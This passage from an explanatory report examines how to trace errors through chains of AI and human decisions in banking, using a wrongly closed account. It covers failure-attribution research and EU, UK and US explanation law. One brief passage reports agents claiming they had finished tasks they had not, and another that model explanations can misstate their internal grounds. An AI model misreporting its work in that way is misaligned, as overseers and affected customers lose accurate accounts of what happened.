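1. Fix the harmful act, meaning one decision by one firm on one date.
2. List everything that went into it, including other systems' outputs and people's judgements.
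3. Recover the version of each system, and the data it used, as they stood at that moment.
4. Correct one input, leave the others alone, and rerun the decision.
5. If the outcome changes, treat that input as the next thing to explain and repeat the steps one stage further up the chain.

Researchers who study failures among AI agents use much the same test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it turns failure into success:

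$$Z(\tau) - Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 1$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of the whole run, and $Z$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The term $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the same run after a correct action replaces the mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$. Earlier steps stay the same, and later steps adjust so that they are correct too. If several mistakes are decisive, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

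For the shopkeeper, the trace could start with bank B's refusal, which was based on her application and the fraud marker. Bank B's software accepts the same application without the marker, so the next step is to explain the marker. Bank A filed it because of its case file, which opened with the triage agent's summary. When the triage agent runs again with the payment references included, it describes a family supporting two parents, so the trace ends at the missing query for those references.

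A single rerun is weak evidence because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the agent runs 20 times on each version of the data, and describes the transfers as currency exchange 18 times without the payment references and once with them. That difference is good evidence that the missing references mattered. If the counts were 18 and 17, the agent would be misreading evidence it already had, and the fault would probably lie in the model or its instructions.

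A person's decision is harder to rerun than a system's, because the analyst who accepted the summary now knows how the case turned out. It would be fairer to give the original and corrected files to reviewers who have never seen the case, without telling them which is which.

Reruns also can't show what counts as a mistake. Deleting the alert would have saved the account too, but the alert was accurate, since her payments did fit the rule. Whether the rule is too broad is a policy question.

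Even among real mistakes, more than one can be decisive. A correct summary would have saved the account, and so would an analyst who opened the payment list. If blame goes to the earliest mistake, it falls on the triage agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later checker whose job was to catch the error, because the failure was still avoidable until that person or system missed it. Under their rule, blame falls on the last person at bank A whose job included checking the summary. The choice of rule matters a great deal to whoever sold bank A the triage agent, but much less to the shopkeeper, because bank A must answer to her either way.

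### Two errors that were each enough

The case gets harder if an outside identity-checking firm has also confused the shopkeeper with someone of the same name and added that person's fraud conviction to her file. Bank A closes any account whose holder has either a fraud conviction or a finding of unlicensed currency exchange on file.

| Triage summary | Conviction record | Bank A's decision |
|---|---|---|
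| Wrong | Wrong | Closes the account |
| Corrected | Wrong | Closes the account |
| Wrong | Corrected | Closes the account |
| Corrected | Corrected | Keeps the account open |

Correcting either error alone would not have kept the account open, so the five steps above would clear both firms. The procedure therefore needs a rule for cases where no single correction changes the outcome. The investigator should correct the errors together, then test each one with the other corrected. In this case, either error closes the account by itself, so both firms must answer for their errors. With $n$ suspected errors there are $2^n$ combinations to try, or 32 for five errors, which software can handle but a panel of human reviewers probably can't.

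Zhang and colleagues' definition gives a different answer because it assumes that everything after the corrected step also goes right. If the identity firm's mistake came first, correcting it saves the account, since the triage agent then gets its part right too. Correcting only the triage agent leaves the false conviction in place. Under this definition, the identity firm takes all the blame. This may help an engineer choose which fault to repair first, but it's a poor way to decide who answers to a customer, because it depends on which firm happened to make its mistake first.

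Some newer work allows for several causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores models against human annotations that can include more than one step that led to the failure. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers repairs that change several steps at once. A language model rates each repair on whether it would solve the problem and how little it alters, but these ratings are predictions because nothing is rerun.

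### What each handover must record

A bank can rerun a decision only if it kept what went into it. Each system should record at least six items whenever it passes a case on. The last column shows what these might look like when the triage agent hands the shopkeeper's case to the analyst.

| Item | What it must cover | In the shopkeeper's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system, the firm, a case number, and the exact data the system received | Bank A's triage agent; amounts, dates, names and currencies for six months; no payment references |
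| Time | When the system read the data and when it passed on the result | Read at 09:14, passed on at 09:15 |
| Model version | The model, its instructions, and any rules or thresholds | The model's release number and the prompt in use that day |
| Confidence | The score and what it measures | 0.82 that an analyst will escalate |
| Stated reason | The grounds that the system gave | Pattern matches unlicensed currency exchange |
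| Human action | Who looked, what they opened, and what they changed | Analyst accepted the summary without opening the payment list |

The confidence entry needs its explanation because a score of 0.82 may only predict that an analyst will escalate a case, and readers can easily mistake it for an 82% chance that the customer is guilty.

The source entry is probably the most useful for finding the mistake. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded what each agent received and produced. With the full record, their software identified the right step in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% when they also removed the descriptions of the task and the system. They also examined 184 failures from an older collection that kept only the agents' outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the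 cause. A bank has the same problem if it keeps the finished summary but discards the queries behind it.

The software around an agent, rather than the agent itself, should record what the agent does. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that could use email, files and other tools. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. So if the triage agent wrote "payment references checked" in its summary, that would not prove it had checked them, but a log of its database queries would. Chen and colleagues used a small program to copy every request to the language model and every response, without changing the agents.

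Most of this record can stay where it is. Bank B needs only a case number that leads back to bank A's file. Sending bank B the shopkeeper's payment records would spread more of her personal data without helping her.

### How well software finds the faulty agent

Tracing a failure by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues gathered 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that were trying to answer questions requiring web searches and file reading. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. This took them about 84 hours, or just under half an hour per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations.

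The collection is called Who&When, and most later work uses it. When Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o, it named the agent most accurately (53.5%) when it read the whole log at once, and the step most accurately (14.2%) when it went through the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, with roughly 90 to 130 steps, its accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero.

Newer models do much better with no special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models from 2026 on part of the same collection. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs, although the percentages imply that there were only 28 such runs. No model named the right step more than 52% of the time.

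Several methods now add an explicit map of how information moved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first works out which steps used which earlier results, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, one agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings, but another leaves out an entry when comparing two lists, so the final answer is five instead of six. The method correctly identifies the comparison as the source of the error. The shopkeeper's summary went wrong in much the same way. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handovers backwards, which also gives the model less to read.

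Knowing that one step relied on another does not show which of them went wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore checks at each important handover whether the receiver misread its source, adopted it without verification, passed on an existing error or repaired one. The map of dependencies alone gave mixed results, but adding these checks raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. In the shopkeeper's case, the checks should find that the triage agent misread its source, the analyst adopted the summary without verification, and bank B passed on an existing error.

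The highest scores come from artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes how researchers built the larger collection Who&When Pro by injecting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known for certain, which is an advantage over human annotation. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple model on the words in each step and found the right step in about 91% of the 6,257 text cases. The same method found the right step in 27% of natural failures from the collection by Chen and colleagues.

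| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, natural | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | Long runs, 156 steps on average | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, injected | 85.4% | 80.3% |

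Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason for much of the gap. Injecting an error can leave traces unrelated to the error. In one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected step in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was almost always correct. Models trained on these cases scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 points. Errors in a bank's systems aren't injected and don't leave such traces, so the results on natural failures are the better guide.

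In these tests, the best methods named the right agent in about seven cases out of ten and the right step in about half. The tests left out the strongest models now available, so current software may do somewhat better. None used bank cases, where the truth is often harder to establish than the answer to a research question.

Naming the firm should be easier than naming the step. An investigator who blames bank A's analyst for the triage agent's error still sends the shopkeeper to the right bank. But bank A needs to know the exact step to repair the fault, and might repair the wrong thing if it trusts the software's first guess. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, rerunning the suspected steps raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. Their method reran only the candidates it had already picked from the log.

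### When the evidence is missing or misleading

Vendors and banks often keep their models and thresholds secret, and they have good reason to, since criminals who know the thresholds can stay below them. But a rerun doesn't require anyone to publish a model. The vendor can run the original and corrected inputs itself while an outside examiner watches, then hand over both results.

Lost data are a worse problem. Banks update customer files and risk scores, and vendors replace their models. By the time the shopkeeper complains, the triage agent may run on a newer model that reads her payments correctly, which would not prove anything about what happened to her. Given the gaps that the FCA found in banks' closure files, some British cases probably can no longer be traced.

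A stated reason can also mislead. A language model generates its explanation the way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match what produced the decision. Zheng and colleagues offer indirect evidence from seven small open models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal signals as the models searched a log for the faulty step. On the shorter runs, one model gave the right answer 14% of the time with the best prompt, while a classifier trained on its internal signals was right 48% of the time. The models' written answers left out much of what was detectable inside them. The experiment covered only small models and their answers about other agents' errors, but it still suggests treating a stated reason as a lead to test by rerunning the decision. A bank that rents its model from a vendor usually lacks the access needed to read the internal signals.

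### Who should have to do the tracing

At present the person harmed does most of the tracing. Andrade found the currency-exchange label only because he kept asking for months, and industry insiders told AlgorithmWatch that banks often cannot correct such mistakes and are not inclined to make the effort. Data protection law may entitle the shopkeeper to some of the records, but she would have to know which firms to ask, and she doesn't know that the marker exists. Each firm in the chain can also blame another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this the "problem of many hands", which makes accountability hard to track in large systems of agents.

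The alternative is a single point of contact. The firm that receives the complaint must accept it, find out where the error came from, and give the person an answer. If the shopkeeper complains to bank B, bank B identifies who filed the marker and passes her complaint to bank A with the case number. Bank A runs the trace because it has the payments. Bank B must still get her an answer by a fixed date, so she doesn't need to learn how the chain works.

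The shopkeeper would still have an important part in it. The method by Jiang and colleagues starts from the message in which a user points out what went wrong, and works backwards. Her statement that the three senders are her brothers is this kind of lead, and nobody at either bank could have supplied it. The method can also identify a missing action, such as a query that an agent should have made. In tests on agents for telecommunications networks, it found about a third more of the true causes than the strongest alternative.

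Banks could fairly object that Bank B only believed a marker and now has to handle another bank's mistake, and that criminals would complain too, partly to learn how they were caught. Bank A would also be investigating itself, and it has an interest in concluding that the fault was someone else's or that there was none. An outside body that could inspect the handover records and repeat the reruns would reduce this problem, though it would cost money. But firms that have to do the tracing have a reason to keep records that make it quick, whereas poor records do the bank little harm when the customer has to do it.

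The accuracy figures are another reason for a single contact. If the shopkeeper had to identify the faulty system before anyone would help her, even the best software would often send her to the wrong place. Her brothers' identity documents and the payment references are enough to show that bank A was wrong about her. The bank can reopen the account while its engineers look for the faulty step, and the firms can settle who pays afterwards.

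## Which decision in a chain must be explained

The brothers' identity documents could clear the shopkeeper, but she will only think of sending them if somebody tells her what bank A believes she did. European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, which is easiest to use when one firm runs one system. In a chain, the firm that produced a score can say that its client made the decision, and the client can say that a member of staff did.

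The law in question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring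 as something a law might authorise. Banks have a legal duty to monitor payments, but that duty doesn't obviously permit them to close accounts without human involvement.

Article 15 lets anyone ask a controller for a copy of their personal data, whether a machine or a person made the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and to information about its significance and likely consequences. Controllers must provide this additional information at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers, so a person's right to it depends largely on whether there was such a decision and which firm made it.

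### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom court papers call OQ, after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so she went to court.

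The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually known as SCHUFA. The judges broke Article 22 into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure", and the judges found this broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
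2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using software to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court called this a gap in legal protection and ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when another firm "draws strongly" on that score to start, carry out or end a contract with the person.

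The ruling sensibly puts the duty to explain on the firm that has the information. But the court did not say how strongly a client must rely on a score for the duty to apply. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. An agency could therefore sell the same score to two clients and owe an explanation for one use but not the other. It may not know how much weight each client gives the score.

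One possible measure is how often the recipient of an adverse output follows it. At the invented bank with a million customers, triage escalated 2,808 cases. The bank closed 62% of those accounts when the closing stage did its own checking, and 90% when it mostly relied on the triage summary. Only the 90% seems close to "almost all cases". Even that isn't conclusive, because careful reviewers would also agree with a summary that was usually right. Rerunning the decisions with corrected summaries would be more informative, though the ruling doesn't require it.

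### The analyst in the middle

Suppose that both of the shopkeeper's banks were in Germany. Five outputs in her case might count as decisions under Article 22.

| Output | What produced it | What happened next | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Bank A's monitoring software | The triage agent opened a case | Probably not a decision, since most alerts lead nowhere |
| Summary | Bank A's triage agent | An analyst accepted it | Arguably a decision, if staff drew strongly on it |
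| Closure | Staff at bank A | She lost her account | A decision, but solely automated only if the staff's part was empty |
| Fraud marker | Bank A, with a staff member confirming it | Bank B's software read it | Probably not solely automated, if the confirmation was real |
| Refusal | Bank B's software | She could not open an account | An automated decision with a significant effect |

The triage summary is the hardest step to classify. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, it could be an automated decision even though an analyst handled the case afterwards, because the analyst accepted it without opening the payment list. The judges in SCHUFA looked at whether the scoring was automated and how much weight the lender gave it, and did not ask whether an employee at the lender had also looked at the application. This weakens the argument Bank A would make, that a person decided because an analyst,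 an investigator and a manager all handled the case.

However, SCHUFA concerned a score that one firm passed to another, whereas bank A both runs the triage agent and employs the analyst. The gap that worried the judges is smaller here because bank A holds all the information, but it remains because the bank can still avoid giving an explanation by saying that a person decided. There is a good argument for extending the ruling to chains inside one firm, though the shopkeeper could not be sure that a court would accept it.

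The right also has an odd limit, because a careful human review can remove it. If the analyst had spent an hour carefully reviewing the case, but had only the misleading summary to work from, the closure would be a human decision, and Article 15(1)(h) would not give the person affected an explanation of it. She would know less about the mistake even though her case had been reviewed more carefully. The quality of human review matters for an appeal, but it is a poor test of whether someone needs an explanation.

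Bank B's refusal is much simpler. Its software found the marker and turned her away within a minute, so bank B probably owes her an explanation. It can tell her only that it found a fraud marker from bank A, but that is useful because she doesn't know the marker exists. Article 15 also entitles her to any available information about the source of data that bank B did not collect from her. Bank B cannot tell her why bank A filed the marker, and if a person at bank A confirmed it, SCHUFA might not require bank A to explain it either. She would then have to ask bank A for a copy of her data and work out the reason herself.

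### What the firm has to explain

SCHUFA established who might owe an explanation, and a later case dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the agency said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

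An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. A court in Vienna later appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to do next. The expert wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

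By contrast, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the person must be able to understand the explanation, because its main purpose is to let them give their side and contest the decision. The firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The judges added that a court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

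The general right of access in Article 15 lets people check whether their data are correct. CK could therefore ask for the credit profile that the operator had received. If that profile differed from the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her, the agency would have to explain how it had produced the profile.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the details were trade secrets. The CJEU held that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. This would help in the shopkeeper's case, because a vendor unwilling to publish the triage agent's instructions could still be made to show them to an authority.

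Explaining how different data would have changed the decision is useful but doesn't fit her case very well. Bank A could truthfully tell her that it would not have closed the account if one person had been paying in instead of three. That is advice about recourse and doesn't address the accusation. The ruling also refers to variations in the data that the system took into account, but her problem was a field that the agent never read. An explanation could therefore describe all the data used in the decision accurately without mentioning "Mum and Dad".

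She might still find the omission by comparing two documents. The first is bank A's response to a request under the general right of access, which should include the payment references because they are her personal data and the bank holds them. The second is the explanation, which should list the data the agent used. If the references appear only in the first document, she has found the omission. But few people would know to compare the two, so it would be better if the bank told her what its system had left out.

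The words "actually applied" matter when a language model is involved, because an agent's stated reason can be unreliable. A bank that copies that reason into a letter could unknowingly give the customer a false explanation.

Authorities have started to fine companies for not properly explaining automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after its automated system rejected credit card applicants with good credit and the company failed to give them adequate reasons when they asked. The case was fairly easy to bring, since one company had made the decisions and no person had been involved in them.

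### The AI Act and its list

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, and its wording seems well suited to chains. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and the person considers that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

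Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so an analyst in the middle of the chain would not defeat the claim. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that people will need Article 86 mainly when the GDPR gives them no explanation, which is roughly the shopkeeper's position with bank A. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

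Unfortunately for her, the right covers only the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The relevant entry is for systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. A bank might assume that money-laundering checks come under that exception.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), money-laundering checks don't fall under the exception for detecting financial fraud, because other EU laws regulate them and they are not related to financial fraud. But this doesn't help the shopkeeper. A system that only looks for money laundering doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it isn't on the list of high-risk systems and doesn't need an exception. It becomes high-risk only if it is functionally linked to credit assessment and also intended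 for that purpose.

Under the draft, the right to an explanation would depend on which crime the software was meant to find, which is slightly strange. If a bank uses one system to look for money laundering and to help set credit scores, the draft treats that system as high-risk. A system mainly intended to detect fraud would stay off the high-risk list even if its output went into a credit score. An innocent customer could suffer the same refusal in either case.

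If bank B's account-opening software calculates a credit score and uses the marker as one input, the software is probably on the list, and bank B would have to explain its refusal. The European Commission treats a bank account as an essential service, but notes that banks don't necessarily assess creditworthiness before opening one. The shopkeeper's business could also affect whether the rule applies. The draft says that sole traders count as natural persons, but it also gives an example in which a system scores the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone and falls outside the rule.

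Two other parts of the draft would be valuable if the list grew to include account closures. First, the draft treats several AI systems as a single system when together they materially influence a decision about someone, and it says this applies to agents that work through linked actions. A bank therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing the work into small, harmless-looking steps. Second, adding a human reviewer would not take a system off the list.

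The draft exempts some summaries, such as those from a system that only summarises medical reports for an official who must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding on healthcare benefits. A summary is much safer when the reader has to check the original. Bank A's agent went further by accusing the shopkeeper of a particular offence, and the analyst never looked at the payments behind the accusation.

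These guidelines are not law and may change. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation on them closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

Article 86 also appears to take effect before the main rules for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed many of the duties for these systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the main rules for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. The delay covers parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The general starting date for the rest of the Act is still 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*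 (2026) and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirm.

On a literal reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. But the rules in Chapter III that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems until then, and it might well be right, so it's safer not to rely on Article 86 before that date.

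Even afterwards, older systems may be exempt. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market or in use before Chapter III takes effect only if their design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, but a private bank could install a credit-scoring system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and owe no explanation under Article 86 for as long as it uses the system.

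### Britain and the United States

The shopkeeper lives in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The old article prohibited most significant decisions made solely by machines unless an exception applied, while the new ones generally allow them, with tighter limits when the firm uses sensitive data such as health or religion. But the firm must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

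The new rules treat a decision as solely automated when no "meaningful human involvement" went into it. A firm judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The shopkeeper could therefore argue that the closure was solely automated, because it followed from a summary that nobody checked. Bank A would reply that three people had approved the closure. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings would help her less than they would in Germany, since British courts may take account of EU rulings made after 2020 but don't have to follow them. Her case against bank B is stronger, because its software refused her without human review.

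In the United States, the duty to give reasons mostly concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The duty also covers many closures of credit accounts, but generally not closures of ordinary deposit accounts like the shopkeeper's, so an American bank could close such an account without having to give a reason under this law.

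She might learn more from bank B. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a firm that turns a consumer down because of a report from a consumer reporting agency must name the agency. The consumer can then get a free copy of the report and dispute it. If bank B were American and the law treated the marker database as such an agency, the bank would have to name the database, but it would not have to explain how bank A had reached its conclusion.

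### Two letters to the shopkeeper

American credit notices also show the limits of giving reasons as a list. A lender typically names a few factors that counted against the applicant, such as a short employment history. Software can now produce a similar list for almost any model by estimating how much each input contributed to the result. For the shopkeeper, it might look like this:

> We have closed your account after a review. The factors that contributed most to your risk score were the number of people paying in (34%), the share of money sent abroad within three days (29%), payments in foreign currency (21%) and your type of business (16%).

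Everything in this letter is true. Three people do pay in, the money does go abroad, and she does run a shop that takes cash. She has nothing to correct, so she may conclude that the bank dislikes customers who send money to their parents. The percentages make the letter look precise, but they describe the score and not the accusation of currency exchange, which is why she lost the account.

A different letter could give her the finding and the evidence behind it:

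> We closed your account because we concluded that you were exchanging currency for other people without a licence. An automated system suggested this and our staff accepted it. The system read the amounts, dates, names and currencies of your transfers over six months. It identified three people each paying you £200 a month, and about £800 a month going abroad. It did not read the payment references, and we did not ask you who these people were. We also placed a warning on a fraud database that other firms use. If we are wrong, please tell us how you know the senders and the recipients, and send any evidence you have, quoting the case number above. We will look at the original payments again.

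She would see the mistake in the letter's first sentence. She would also learn what the system overlooked, what evidence would help, and why bank B turned her away. The letter contains no formula, and she doesn't need to know how a language model works to understand it.

A bank may object that letters like this teach criminals how to avoid detection. To some extent they could, since a launderer who learned that payment references matter could start writing "Mum and Dad" on every payment. But references are easy to fake, so the bank should ask for stronger evidence anyway, such as proof that the senders are her brothers. The list of factors is arguably more helpful to a launderer, because it reveals the three-day limit and what the scoring model weighs most heavily. Bank A can state its finding without revealing any thresholds, though secrecy rules about suspicion reports may still force it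 to leave out part of the finding.

A letter also has to cover every finding that was enough on its own to close the account. In the version of the case with two errors, bank A had the mistaken summary and a fraud conviction that belonged to someone else. If the bank told her only about the currency exchange, she could disprove that and still lose the account because of a conviction she had never heard of. An explanation based on changing one fact at a time could be worse. It might suggest that neither error mattered, because correcting either one alone would still leave the account closed.

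Bank A can write a letter like this only if it recorded what the agent read and what its staff opened. A language model could draft the letter, as long as the facts come from those records. Bank B can write a much shorter letter, stating that it refused her because of a marker, which firm filed the marker and when, and that the bank made no other check.

Banks could also test their explanations before sending them to customers. A bank could create case files that each contain one false or missing fact, produce explanation letters from them, and give the letters to volunteers who have been told the true facts. If most volunteers can find the mistake and say what evidence would correct it, the explanation is good enough for a customer to use in contesting a decision. The list of factors would probably fail this test, since a volunteer playing the shopkeeper would agree with every line.

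## What a bank may tell a customer it suspects

Bank A would help the shopkeeper most by writing to tell her what it concluded and asking for evidence against that conclusion. But it also sent the authorities a suspicion report about her, and an employee who tells her so may be committing the crime of tipping off, which means unlawfully revealing to a customer that a suspicion report or investigation exists. Banks often respond to this risk by giving no reason. The law usually lets them say more, though how much depends on the country.

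### Why the reports are secret

Secrecy mainly protects investigations. A launderer who learns that a bank has reported one payment can move the rest of the money before anyone freezes it. The European Union's new rulebook against money laundering, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), gives this as its main justification, and its preamble adds that disclosure might damage the reputation of the people involved. Protecting a customer's reputation is a poor reason to keep the report from her, though a good one to keep it from others, such as her suppliers. American regulators also worry that banks would report less if customers found out about the reports, and that suspects might threaten the staff who filed them.

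In Britain, the offence is in section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. Someone working in a regulated business, such as a bank, commits it by disclosing that a person has made a suspicion report, or that a money-laundering investigation is under way or under consideration. The disclosure must be likely to prejudice an investigation. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation*, a guide for solicitors, adds that the person must know or suspect that it is likely to do so. An internal report to the bank's own reporting officer counts as a suspicion report, so the offence can apply before anyone outside bank A knows of its suspicion about the shopkeeper. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

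In R v Osmond (2026), the Court of Appeal considered for the first time the part of the tipping-off offence that covers revealing an investigation. Cooley's *When 'Everyone Knows' Doesn't Cut It* explains that the Serious Fraud Office had phoned a solicitor about a £4 million loan that passed through his firm, and he told his client the next day. He argued that the loan was part of a wider investigation that had already been in the news. The court held that telling the client about a part of the investigation he didn't know about could still be tipping off. Prosecutors need to show only that the disclosure was likely to harm the investigation when it was made, not that it did. The judges observed that telling the target about an investigation is inherently likely to prejudice it.

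It is less clear whether a bank may discuss the facts behind a report. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2013), a case summary from a London solicitors' association, describes a High Court ruling that section 333A covers the information in the report as well as the fact that someone made it. On a broad reading, bank A could not mention the transfers abroad, because they are in its report. But the shopkeeper made those transfers herself, and the test of likely prejudice still applies. *Tipping off under POCA*, by the law firm TLT, warns businesses to be careful after Osmond but says it would overstate the ruling to conclude that every official enquiry prevents all communication with a client. It is probably safe in most cases to ask the shopkeeper who sends her money, but much riskier to tell her that bank A has reported her for exchanging currency.

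### The European Union's explanation and its exception

Article 76(5) of the EU regulation lets banks make decisions through automated processes, or through processes that involve AI, on three conditions:

1. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
2. A decision to start, refuse or end a relationship with a customer needs meaningful human intervention to make sure that it is accurate and appropriate. So does a decision to check the customer more or less closely.
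3. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion.

These conditions would fix a problem with the GDPR, under which a careful human review can remove the right to an explanation. A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case* describes an example from 2024. Software at the Dutch bank bunq flagged a customer's payment, and staff then decided to investigate him and block his account. The court ruled that this was not automated decision-making, so bunq did not have to explain the software's logic. Article 76(5) requires both human involvement and an explanation, and it covers decisions that merely result from a process involving AI.

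Bank B would also have to change its procedure if it were in the EU. Its software refused the shopkeeper within a minute, too quickly for meaningful human intervention. The bank also might not be allowed to feed the fraud marker into the software, unless consulting the database was part of its customer checks.

Whether the third condition helps her depends on how broadly the exception is read. On a narrow reading, she cannot challenge the decision to report her or get an explanation of it, but she can do both for the closure. On a broad reading, the exception covers any decision that "relates to" a report, including a closure based on the same payments. The narrow reading seems better, because the regulation treats reporting and ending a relationship as separate acts. The broad reading would also deny an explanation to the customers facing the most serious accusations. No court has ruled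 on this, because the regulation applies to banks only from 10 July 2027.

Even on the narrow reading, Article 73 bars a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a report, that it has assessed their transactions for possible reporting (even if it found nothing), or that a money-laundering analysis may be under way. Unlike the British offence, this ban has no test of likely prejudice, so a bank can't defend a disclosure by showing that it was harmless.

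Bank A could still tell the shopkeeper which of her payments it could not explain and what documents it needs, because it has to understand its customers whether or not it suspects them. It could then consider her answer and reverse the closure. It probably could not tell her that an agent had assessed the payments as signs of unlicensed currency exchange. The exception therefore lets an innocent customer learn most of what she needs to reply, but little of what she would need to find the fault in the bank's system.

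### Britain's rules on closing accounts

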